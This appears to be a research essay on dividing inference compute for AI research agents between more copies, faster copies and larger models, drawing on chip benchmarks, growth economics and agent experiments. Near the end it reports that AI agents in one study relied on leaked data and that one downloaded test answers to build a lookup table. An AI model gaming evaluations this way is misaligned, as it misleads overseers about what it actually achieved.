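Erdil's rule of thumb is that token speed falls with the square root of model size, for models that use all their parameters on every token. Google's PaLM models fit this closely. Their best times per token were 4 milliseconds at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion.

So a model four times as large has about half the top speed. At any given speed it is also closer to its top speed, so compute per copy rises faster than size. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of size, as Erdil assumes, the simplified model implies that at 100 tokens a second, a 280-billion-parameter model needs about six times as many chips as Llama 3 70B, rather than four times as many.

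This makes size a less attractive use of the budget than the previous section suggested. If λ = 0.5 and φ = 1, moving to the model four times as large cuts the best speed from 192 to 91 tokens a second and roughly halves the number of copies. If the larger model were no more capable, research output would fall to about a third, compared with a half if compute were simply proportional to size. The larger model is therefore worth using only if γ is above about 0.78, up from the earlier threshold of 0.5. At λ = 0.75, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.89. Both new thresholds are roughly halfway between λ and φ.

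Davidson's assumption about capability gives a γ of about 1.2, which is still well above these thresholds, but his cross-check of 0.68 is now below both. However, size reduces speed less in the full model than under the square-root rule. Llama 3.1 405B is almost six times as large as Llama 3 70B, yet its top speed is only 35% lower, compared with the 58% that the square-root rule would predict. With those numbers, the threshold at λ = 0.5 would be closer to 0.6, so I wouldn't rule out the larger model based on the cross-check.

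The top speed of a mixture-of-experts model depends most on the number of parameters it uses per token. DeepSeek-V3 has far more parameters in total than Llama 3 70B but a higher top speed in Erdil's model. In *NVIDIA Blackwell Raises Bar in New InferenceMAX Benchmarks*, Harris reports 1,000 tokens a second per user for gpt-oss, a small open model from OpenAI, on NVIDIA's B200 chip.

### Measurements on newer chips

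SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips, measured the frontier directly in May 2026 (*GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*). It ran DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on two NVIDIA systems. The GB200 system has fast links among 72 chips, while the B200 system has them only within groups of eight.

The number of copies a chip can support is proportional to the tokens per chip divided by the speed of each copy. The table gives κ for each step up in speed, calculated from this ratio.

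| Tokens a second per copy | GB200 tokens a second per chip | κ since the row above | B200 tokens a second per chip | κ since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | – | 12,292 | – |
| 45 | 12,508 | 1.2 | 10,853 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 1.4 | 9,185 | 1.6 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 1.7 | 6,968 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 2.1 | 3,047 | 3.9 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 3.2 | 941 | 6.3 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 5.2 | 583 | 3.6 |
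| 200 | 432 | 6.2 | 332 | 3.0 |
| 250 | 186 | 4.8 | 193 | 3.4 |

On the GB200, quadrupling the speed from 25 to 100 tokens a second takes 8.3 times the compute per copy. This almost exactly matches the rule of thumb, κ = 1.5, but partly by luck, because κ rises from 1.2 to over 2 between those speeds. Doubling the speed again, to 200, takes another 31 times the compute. κ = 1.5 is therefore a fair average up to 100 tokens a second but badly wrong at higher speeds.

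Interpolating between the measured steps gives the best speeds for φ = 1, in tokens a second.

| λ | κ at the best speed | Llama 3 70B on H100, simplified model | DeepSeek R1 on B200, measured | DeepSeek R1 on GB200, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 136 | 40 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 192 | 62 | 82 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 207 | 71 | 98 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 219 | 82 | 113 |

The measured speeds are much lower than those from the simplified model, though the AI models and chips also differ. The measured speeds also depend more on λ, because κ starts rising earlier. If copies keep their chips while waiting for experiments and φ is 0.75, the best speed on the GB200 at λ = 0.5 drops from 82 to about 55.

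Running AI researchers too fast is a worse mistake than running them too slowly. At λ = 0.5, a developer that runs its copies on GB200s at 25 tokens a second loses 29% of the research output it could have had, while one that runs them at 200 tokens a second loses 65%.

On the B200 curve, κ rises above 6 between 100 and 125 tokens a second and then falls to about 3, so more than one speed can satisfy κ = φ/λ. With λ = 0.2, a developer that stopped at the first such speed, near 100 tokens a second, would get about a sixth less research than one running its copies at 250. It is safer to compare research output across the whole curve.

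These results depend on the workload, but the wall remains. In another SemiAnalysis test of DeepSeek R1, with prompts eight times as long and 8-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones, κ on the GB200 was about 1.8 between 76 and 120 tokens a second and about 6 between 120 and 164.

Different generations of chips improve different parts of the curve. In Erdil's model, two generations of NVIDIA chips, from the V100 to the H100, raised the top speed of Llama 3 70B by only 45%, from 105 to 152 tokens a second without speculative decoding. NVIDIA claims a much larger improvement in the middle of the curve, with the cost per million tokens at 75 tokens a second falling from $1.56 on the H200 to about $0.10 on the GB200.

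*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares NVIDIA's next system, Rubin, with the GB300, an improved version of the GB200. For the same power, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per copy, and about four times as many at around 200. This widening lead lowers κ by about 1 on average between those speeds, so Rubin favors faster copies as well as more of them. Rubin can also serve DeepSeek R1 at 350 tokens a second, which neither older system can do, although κ is about 3 at that speed. The Rubin figures come from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack, and nobody has independently verified them.

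Rubin's memory has 2.8 times the bandwidth of the GB300's, but Ibarra and colleagues doubt that its latency is any better. More bandwidth alone raises the maximum serial speed only slowly. Groq's chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, yet in the 2024 data Erdil used, they were only two to three times as fast as the best service on NVIDIA chips.

### Getting past the wall with software

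Speculative decoding can reduce latency by having a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own, and the small model drafts again from there. The rejection rule ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

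If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8, a five-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass by Erdil's formula. The large model reads its parameters and waits for communication between chips only once for those 3.4 tokens. In Erdil's results, speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 at a 12% higher cost per token.

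Drafting doesn't help where arithmetic is the limit, because the large model still has to process every token. It stretches the fast part of the curve to the right. If every speed doubled at the same compute per copy, κ at 200 tokens a second would equal the old κ at 100, and the best speed would double for any λ. The SemiAnalysis tests of DeepSeek R1 already use a form of drafting, so adding this gain to the measured speeds would count it twice.

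Better scheduling on the chip can also raise the maximum speed. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, an eight-chip B200 server could run GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, at about 3,000 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The best result with conventional software is 256 tokens a second. Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, and starting and stopping them takes most of the time at high speeds. A newer system, TileRT, turns the whole model into one program that stays running on the chip. It reached 494 tokens a second in August 2026, but each server could handle only one request at a time.

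On longer prompts, TileRT ran at 340 tokens a second, while conventional software on the GB300 ran at 154 while serving 12 requests at once. Each TileRT copy used about 3.3 times as many chips and ran 2.2 times as fast, which again makes κ about 1.5. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different chips and number formats. A developer with important serial work may therefore find a second practical speed well beyond the point where the curve for conventional software becomes steep.

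### Long contexts, tool calls and uneven demand

Erdil's main results and the May 2026 measurements use short texts, but an AI researcher may have to work from a long record of code and results. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache and reads them again for each new token. Copies in a batch share the parameters, but each has its own cache.

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. With a context of 100,000 tokens, it has to read 36 gigabytes of cached results for each new token. In a batch of more than seven copies, these reads add up to more than the model's 244 gigabytes of parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, the cache reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens, however large the batch. Slow copies therefore lose most of the discount from batching. This keeps κ closer to 1 over the slower part of the curve, so long contexts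 are probably a reason to run copies faster. The effect is smaller for models that compress the cache, such as DeepSeek-V3, which stores about a sixth as much per token.

An agent often stops to run code, then continues with almost the same context. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from real coding sessions, with pauses for tool calls and a median input of 140,000 tokens, about 99% of which a system could in principle reuse from storage. In one of these tests, eight-chip servers beat 72-chip systems because the software that assigned requests to chips couldn't keep up on the larger systems. Short tests may therefore be a poor guide to how chips rank when they run research agents.

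Batching also requires enough requests at the same time. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) finds that the cost per token rises steeply when few requests arrive. Even busy systems lose some throughput in live service. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that 288 chips produced 2.49 million tokens a second in an offline test and 1.56 million in a test that imitated live service.

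A research lab can avoid some of this loss, because it decides when its copies work and can keep a queue of less urgent tasks. It can also move chips between slow and fast copies as its needs change. SemiAnalysis considers this flexibility a major advantage of ordinary AI chips over ones built only for speed, since a company that buys specialized chips has to guess how much fast work it will have.

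## Historical estimates of the returns to parallel researchers

If φ = 1 and κ is about 1.5, as it is on real hardware at moderate speeds, running more copies is a better use of compute than running faster ones only when λ is above 0.67. Writers on AI progress use values of λ on both sides of this threshold, from 0.4 to 1, and hardly any of them measured the value they use.

### Where the values come from

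The best-known data for growth models like Jones's come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with the progress it produced in a range of industries, products and firms. For example, it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the density of computer chips doubling at the usual rate.

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ = 1 in their main results. In slides for the paper, they explain that there is "no consensus on the right value of λ", and that measuring research by spending already allows for differences in talent. They add that a different λ would change only the size of the trend they find. In the chip example, where the same rate of progress came to require 18 times as many researchers, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 if λ = 1, 8.7 if λ = 0.75 and 3.2 if λ = 0.4. The paper's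 conclusion that ideas got harder to find holds in all three cases. The value of λ matters more to a developer choosing between more copies of an AI researcher and faster ones.

An appendix table gives results for λ = 3/4, as a check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* follows Bloom and colleagues in using 3/4, for an economy in which research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the value conservative and say that λ is hard to estimate. They also cite Jones and Williams for some evidence that λ is above 0.5, which is consistent with either side's view.

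Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate AI progress after AI systems take over all AI research. They set λ to 0.6, and a footnote says they are "not aware of good evidence" about it. (Elsewhere they link to a meta-regression, a statistical review of published estimates, to illustrate that parallel researchers duplicate work, but they don't use it to set the value.)

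Their simulation varies λ × α instead of λ alone, where α is the share of software progress that comes from research labor rather than experiments. The product ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. If α stays at 0.5, that range implies a λ between 0.3 and 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that parallel researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, so some of the range presumably reflects uncertainty about α.

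The lowest value is 0.4, which Ryan Greenblatt has used as about the harshest penalty he has heard of. At that value, 50 times as many workers are worth about as much as workers who think five times as fast. Greenblatt believes the number came from studies of software engineering, but he doesn't name one.

An estimate of λ from software teams could mean different things depending on whether the study measured how much code they write or how soon they finish one product. Programmers working on one product have to make their parts fit together, whereas a research lab can give new researchers an unrelated project. A λ estimated from single products would therefore probably be too low for a whole lab.

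### Why growth data can't separate λ from β

The problem goes deeper than a shortage of studies. In the standard equation, technology grows at the rate

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Suppose that research effort R grows at a steady rate g_R, and that technology also grows at a steady rate. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

0 = λ g_R − β g_A

so that

β g_A = λ g_R, or λ/β = g_A/g_R

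Economists can observe both growth rates, but when growth is steady these give only the ratio of λ to β. If the number of researchers grows and progress doesn't speed up, researchers may be duplicating one another's work (a low λ), or ideas may have become much harder to find (a high β).

Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the whole economy with λ = 1, and 2.4 with λ = 3/4, so the ratio of λ to β is almost unchanged. The last two rows of the table extrapolate to other values of λ by keeping the ratio at 1 to 3.1.

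| λ | β | Technology growth if research effort grows 4% a year | Immediate effect of 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.29% | 100 times faster |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.25% | 32 times faster |
| 0.6 | 1.86 | 1.29% | 16 times faster |
| 0.4 | 1.24 | 1.29% | 6 times faster |

Average historical growth doesn't distinguish between these rows, but their predicted effects of a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers differ by a factor of 16. The last column is the relevant one for a developer with enough compute for 100 copies.

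A sudden change in the number of researchers would help to estimate λ. If a field doubled its researchers overnight, progress would speed up by a factor of 2^λ. The growth rate would then drift back to its old level as the easier ideas ran out. For small changes, the equation implies that half of the extra growth disappears after ln 2/(λ g_R) years. With research effort growing at g_R = 4% a year, that is 23 years if λ = 0.75 and 43 years if λ = 0.4. Over periods that long, wars, recessions and new industries would obscure the effect.

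AI research moves faster. Tadepalli uses a staff growth rate of 0.86 log points a year for leading AI companies, which multiplies staff numbers by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, half of the extra growth would disappear after about 13 months if λ = 0.75, and after two years if λ = 0.4. So researchers might be able to estimate λ fairly quickly from an AI company's records if it doubled its staff without changing anything else. In practice, a company that hires this quickly also buys more chips, and many of the new people need training before they contribute much.

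### Returns to software research

Several groups have estimated how much software progress AI researchers get for their effort. They estimate r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, rather than λ. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates r by comparing the speed of software progress with the growth of research effort. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading system at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

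Tadepalli lists estimates of r from computer vision, language models and computer chess, with central values between about 0.8 and 4. But r is a ratio of growth rates, so it has the same problem as the data for the whole economy. In Tadepalli's formula, λ cancels out.

Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β. They start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, raise it to as much as 4 to account for better capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, then lower it to 1.2, mainly because hardware is fixed in their scenario and returns tend to worsen over time. This estimate of r does not determine λ. If α = 0.5, r is 1.2 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 and when λ = 0.9 and β = 0.375. With κ = 1.5 and φ = 1, a developer should use compute for faster researchers if λ is 0.6 and for more copies if it is 0.9.

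Davidson and Houlden's simulation sensibly draws r and λα separately, so a draw with a high λα also gets a high β and still matches the historical record. They describe λα as less important, which is fair for their question, since r determines whether progress accelerates and λα affects only how quickly it does so. How to divide a compute budget, by contrast, depends on λ relative to φ and γ, and not on β.

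### The argument for φ = 1

There is even less historical evidence about φ, because the number of researchers has changed enormously over the past century but the speed at which they think has not. The usual value of φ = 1 is therefore based on an argument rather than on historical data.

If every thought, conversation and experiment in a research field took half as long, the field would make the same discoveries in the same order, in half the time. If A(t) is the original path of technology, the new path is A(2t), so technology improves twice as fast at any given level. This is true for any λ and any β, and we don't need data to establish it, because the speedup is equivalent to a change in the units of time.

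A developer can't double the speed of the whole field, which weakens this argument. Faster inference speeds up the thinking inside one company, but experiments take as long as before, and rival labs publish and factories produce new chips at the same pace. The argument gives φ = 1 only when the work doesn't have to wait for any of these.

Davidson and Houlden, for example, estimate the initial speed-up from automation by replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Since they give labor and experiment compute equal weight, the extra speed makes software progress 30^0.5, or about 5.5, times as fast. The extra copies make it only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, times as fast, because λ applies to them as well. Together, they make progress about 15 times as fast. The scarcity of experiments halves both exponents, so speed keeps its advantage, whereas time spent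 waiting for experiments would lower only φ.

However, the main equation in the same paper applies λ to all research input, including speed, as Tadepalli's does. Making researchers 30 times as fast would then give a factor of only 2.8, and the two changes together would give a factor of 7.7, so speed would lose its advantage over copies. The paper is a forecast of overall progress, where this inconsistency is one uncertainty among many, but for dividing a budget it matters more than whether λ is 0.6 or 0.75.

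A few tools have partly substituted for faster thinking by speeding up one step of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959 that saved researchers trips to the library. They note that it sped up research very little, as one would expect if library trips were a small part of the work.

Projects with the same number of person-years can also differ in length. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 1, 100 people working for two years should make about 32% more progress than 200 people working for one year, where progress means research effort adjusted for duplication. In principle, someone could look for that difference in the records of many such projects. But the longer project also has twice as long to run experiments and read what other groups publish, so the comparison would measure the value of calendar time relative to people. Faster thinking is probably worth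 less than calendar time.

### Whether λ for people applies to copies

Even a good estimate of λ for people might be wrong for AI. One reason to expect a higher value is that the best candidates tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows, whereas all copies of an AI model are equally able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, argue that this fall in ability explains about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers. If removing it halves the gap between λ and 1, a λ of 0.75 becomes about 0.88, and a λ of 0.4 becomes 0.7, which is just high enough to favor copies at κ = 1.5.

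However, this correction requires an estimated λ, and 0.75 was an assumption. It may also count the same effect twice, since Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort already accounts for differences in talent.

People disagree about what would happen if a lab could clone one excellent researcher. Those who favor a λ near 1 argue that new hires come from a limited pool and get worse on average as the lab grows, while the clones would stay excellent. They add that the clones would start with the same ideas and training but could learn new fields and develop new ideas, as engineers already do.

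Skeptics accept that two or three clones of a researcher might produce two or three times as much. They worry about a company made up entirely of clones, where everyone has the same biases and no one notices what the original researcher would have missed. They think science depends on collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people. They also doubt that five instances of a chatbot would come up with ideas five times as good as one would.

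A small example suggests that both sides could be right, but about teams of different sizes. Suppose that each person in a varied group has a 5% chance of finding any given useful idea. Each copy of an AI model has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in one half of them, and no chance of finding those in the other half. One person and one copy then find the same number of ideas on average.

| Researchers | Ideas found by different people | Ideas found by copies of one model |
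|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The difference between people and copies is hard to see with two researchers, but with 100, the people have found nearly everything while the copies can't find more than half. A high λ measured on a few copies could therefore be far too high for a large population.

Shared blind spots, however, are a better argument for using several different models than for speed. One copy at 100 times the speed will miss the same half of the ideas, so blind spots eventually reduce the return to speed as well. The case for speed is that a single fast copy avoids duplicating work if it keeps a record of what it has tried.

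Variety among researchers also helps only if they can combine their ideas. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played against a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. Kasparov won, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show how much ability can be worth. The team had far more variety than any set of clones, but it could play only one move at a time, and voting is a crude way to choose a move.

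AI copies could coordinate better than human researchers. People have to coordinate through language, which Davidson and Houlden call slow and imperfect. Copies of a model might instead directly share the lists of numbers that represent their thoughts internally. Davidson and Houlden guess that better coordination could be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

An equal gain for teams of every size would not change λ, but Davidson and Houlden expect the gain to help large teams in particular. If a team of 1,000 got the whole gain and a single copy got none, a λ of 0.6 would rise to between 0.76 and 0.93, enough to favor copies at κ = 1.5. This is a guess about future AI systems, and Davidson and Houlden admit that it may overlap with their other guesses. Copies that communicate in ordinary text have to use tokens to read one another's work.

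In a small, well-organized team, λ is probably higher for AI copies than for people, because copies lose less to poor communication and adding more of them doesn't mean recruiting weaker researchers. I wouldn't assume it is also higher for thousands of copies of one model, because better coordination would have to make up for the lack of variety. In both cases, the starting value for people is a guess.

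### What each value implies

The table assumes φ = 1, a fixed model and a budget of 1,000 reference copies. The numbers in brackets show how many times as much research the better choice produces. If copies spend a quarter of each cycle waiting for experiments and keep their chips while they wait, φ falls to 0.75 and the dividing line at κ = 1.5 falls from 0.67 to 0.5. More copies would then be the better choice at λ = 0.6.

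| λ | Who uses it | Basis | Better use at κ = 1 | Better use at κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Greenblatt, as a harsh case | Recalled from unnamed software engineering studies | Speed (63) | Speed (6.3) |
| Above 0.5 | Jones and Williams | Some evidence for a lower limit | Speed, unless λ = 1 | Speed below 0.67, copies above |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | Assumed | Speed (16) | Speed (1.6) |
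| 0.75 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Assumed, following Bloom and colleagues | Speed (5.6) | Copies (1.8) |
| 0.88 | Nobody; 0.75 with half the penalty removed | Ekerdt and Wu's argument applied to an assumed value | Speed (2.4) | Copies (4.2) |
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues, in their main results | Assumed | Equal | Copies (10) |

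## Experiments with research agents and test-time compute

Historical data can't give a precise estimate of λ, partly because nobody can rerun a decade of research with twice as many people. But a developer can give the same problem to one AI agent, then to eight, and compare the results.

### From one agent to eight

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of AI agents at Meta on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. The teams had one, two, four or eight agents, each with its own GPU, and worked for 72 hours. Each team attempted each competition three times with different random seeds. The score is a percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants the team would have beaten.

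The agents share a database of solutions and don't wait for one another to finish. When an agent is free, the system gives it an earlier solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine, picking good solutions more often than bad ones. The agent writes and runs code on its GPU until it has something to submit. The system then scores the submission on data that the agent can't see and adds it to the database.

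| Team | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents, no shared results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 agents, stronger model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The last row uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the others use Gemini 3.0 Pro. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points.

Eight agents working for 3 hours scored 3.1 points more than one agent working for 24 hours, though both used 24 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the gap grows to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. But the single agent stopped after 72 hours, and both larger gaps match the eight agents' lead over its 72-hour score, so they seem to compare eight agents with one that had used less compute. If the single agent's score had continued along the fitted curve described below, the gap at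 144 GPU-hours would have been about 5 points.

Most of the benefit came from the first four agents. Four agents scored as well in 3 hours as one agent did in 24, using half the GPU-hours. Going from four agents to eight added 3 points after 3 hours and nothing after 72. At 96 GPU-hours, four agents scored 71.2 and eight averaged 68.8, but this gap could easily be chance.

Without shared results, eight agents were still faster than one at first, but they ended at about the same level. This is weaker evidence than it seems that parallel researchers need to learn from one another. The version without sharing also made each agent start afresh after every submission, with no memory of its own earlier attempts, while the single agent could build on all its earlier work. Eight agents that remembered only their own work would probably score above 65.2, so the table overstates the value of sharing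 between agents.

Reliable scores mattered about as much as the number of agents. When eight agents measured the quality of their own solutions, they reached 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as a single agent with hidden scoring, and they didn't improve after that. In one case, a mismatch between labels made an agent's code report a perfect score whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on such a score will keep the faulty solution as its best and build on it. Adding agents is therefore worth much less in a lab that can't tell which of their results are right.

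### The fitted law and the best number of agents

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores of all four team sizes over the 72 hours. With N agents working for t hours, the percentile rank is

P = 100 × g/(g + 1)

g = a × log(ct + 1) × log(bN + 1)

where a = 0.973, b = 4.854 and c = 2.631. (The logarithms have to be base 10 for these constants to reproduce the measured scores.) The quantity g is the number of human entrants the team beats for each one it doesn't beat, so g = 3 means a percentile rank of 75. The formula fits well overall, with an R² of 0.98. For eight agents and 72 hours it gives 78, and the team scored 76.0.

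Let H be the budget in GPU-hours, so that N × t = H. (C still means inference compute, a different budget.) P rises whenever g does, so the best team is the one that maximizes the product of the two logarithms.

One percent more agents raises log(bN + 1) by

bN / [(bN + 1) × ln(bN + 1)] percent

and the same expression with ct in place of bN gives the effect of one percent more time. Because the budget is fixed, one percent more agents means one percent less time, so the two effects have to be equal at the optimum. This is the condition for an interior optimum from earlier, λ = φ/κ, with κ = 1 and time in place of speed. The expression falls steadily as bN or ct grows, so the two effects are equal only when bN = ct. Substituting t = H/N gives

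N* = √(cH/b)

With 24 GPU-hours, the best number of agents, N*, is 3.6, or about four agents running for six hours. With 192 GPU-hours, it is about ten agents running for 19 hours, though no one tested more than eight. N* grows with the square root of the budget, so a developer with four times the GPU-hours should use twice as many agents for twice as long.

| Agents | Predicted score with 24 GPU-hours | Predicted score with 192 GPU-hours |
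|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 60.3 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 59.6 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 58.8 | 73.8 |
| 16 | 56.2 | 73.6 |

The predicted scores vary very little near the optimum. With 192 GPU-hours, any team of four to sixteen agents is predicted to score within about a point of the best.

The law has an interior optimum because the local exponent of each logarithm falls as its input grows. Measured by its effect on g, the exponent on the number of agents is 0.47 with one agent, 0.38 with two, 0.32 with four and 0.26 with eight. The exponent on time falls from 0.41 at 3 hours to 0.19 at 72. Once the developer has increased one input a lot, increasing the other has a higher return. If both exponents were constant, it would be best to spend the whole budget on one input.

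Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this form because it meets certain requirements, such as diminishing returns, so the interior optimum comes partly from an assumption. But the scores are also evidence for one. Between one and four agents, the average exponent on agents is about 0.45 after 3, 24 and 72 hours. Between four and eight, it is 0.18 after 3 hours, 0.04 after 24 and slightly negative after 72. The exponent on time stays between 0.2 and 0.3 over the same runs.

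So adding agents had a higher return than adding time up to four agents, and a lower return after that. The drop is much sharper than the fitted law allows. It looks more like the ceiling on parallel work that Trammell describes, although the scores are too noisy to be sure. If the drop is real, the advice to use ten agents with 192 GPU-hours is wrong. Interpolation between the measured scores gives about 74.6 for four agents after 48 hours, while eight agents reached 71.8 after 24.

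The recommended team changes again with the stronger model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues assumed that b depends on how the agents work together and not on which model they run, so they kept its value and refitted a and c using runs with one and two agents. This gave a = 2.673 and c = 0.481. With 24 GPU-hours, the best team is two agents running for 12 hours, and with 192 GPU-hours it is four agents running for 48 hours.

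They tested the refitted law on the eight-agent runs, which they had left out of the fit, and report a typical error of 3.6 points. But the errors are largest where they matter most for choosing between more agents and more time. The law predicts a score of 62.4 for eight agents after 3 hours, but they scored 71.7. That is also higher than the 69.6 it predicts for two agents working for 12 hours, the split it recommends for the same budget. After 72 hours, the eight agents scored 83.1, below the predicted 86.9. The refitted law therefore overstates how much the stronger model gains from extra time, which is why it recommends small teams working for longer.

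### What a budget of GPUs leaves out

The study divides up GPUs for running experiments rather than inference compute, so these exponents are not λ and φ. Each additional agent comes with another GPU, so the 0.45 measures the combined value of an agent and the hardware to test its ideas. A lab that adds agents without adding experiment compute should expect a smaller gain.

Time is also an imperfect substitute for speed, since extra hours allow more experiments as well as more thinking, as in longer human projects. Both exponents therefore probably overestimate λ and φ. The study can't establish which is further off, so a developer can't use it to decide whether inference compute is better used for more copies or for faster ones.

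Competitions are also easier to measure than most research, since each has one agreed score. Many winning solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts may simply give a model more chances to recall one. They also tried the system on 20 tasks from recent research papers, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they checked the code by hand, they found that five of those 11 results relied on leaked data or other unfair advantages. On one task, an agent had downloaded the test answers and built a lookup table.

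In the study, eight agents with the stronger model scored as much in 3 hours as eight with the weaker model did in 24. This doesn't give a value of γ, because the two models may differ in training as much as in size.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that their preference for more parallel work is specific to their system and not a general claim about AI teams. Agents in their system never have to agree on a plan or fit their code together, and a bad idea wastes only the time spent on it. λ could be much lower in a project where every part has to work with every other part.

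### Thinking longer between experiments

A developer can also give a single researcher more inference compute while keeping its experiment compute fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this as part of a benchmark of research judgment, which covers how well a model designs experiments and interprets results.

The model under test acts as a researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The researcher runs one experiment at a time on a single H100 chip and can use up to 40 hours of GPU time, with an overall limit of 120 hours. Thinking doesn't count toward the GPU limit. The eight tasks are unpublished and cover subjects such as choosing training data and training small language models.

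At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of GPU time and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, with six runs per task.

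| Reasoning effort | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 1.07 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |

They then made the model think even more by not letting it sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks in this test, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as it was at maximum effort, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, and raised the total cost by 53%.

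That works out to an exponent of about 0.76 on total cost, but the interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.8, which rules out very little. Since the total also includes the coding model and the GPU, the number of thinking tokens presumably rose by more than 53%, so the exponent on thinking alone would be lower.

The transcripts suggest that thinking helps because it can partly replace experiments. Foreseeing a bad result saves the GPU time needed to produce it. With the extra tokens, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. It canceled about 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 at ordinary maximum effort.

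The earlier formulas for waiting assume that a copy does nothing useful until its results arrive, but in TasteVal the extra thinking happened during the wait. The model proposed about 23 experiments in 40 GPU-hours, so the average experiment took a little under two hours. Generating 200,000 tokens of thinking takes about 42 minutes at 80 tokens a second, well within that wait. At 25 tokens a second it takes 2.2 hours, so the experiment would usually finish first. A faster copy can therefore plan its next experiment better even when it can't start it any sooner.

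More thinking was still an expensive way to improve the researcher. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.30 without being forced to think longer. The long-thinking version of Opus 5.0 cost 42% more to run, and the difference between their multipliers was not statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the extra thinking was worth 1.4 months of progress in new models. This favors using the best model available, though not necessarily the largest, since the newer model may be better trained rather than larger.

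All these exponents depend heavily on the choice of measure. At maximum effort, Opus 5.0 was 2.2 times as efficient as at low effort, but its final result was only about 21% better. Both figures are correct, but a developer comparing more thinking with more copies or a larger model has to use the same measure for all three.

The tasks also have quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none had a component new to the literature. Each run had only one researcher, so TasteVal gives no estimate of λ. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

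### Repeated sampling, longer reasoning and larger models

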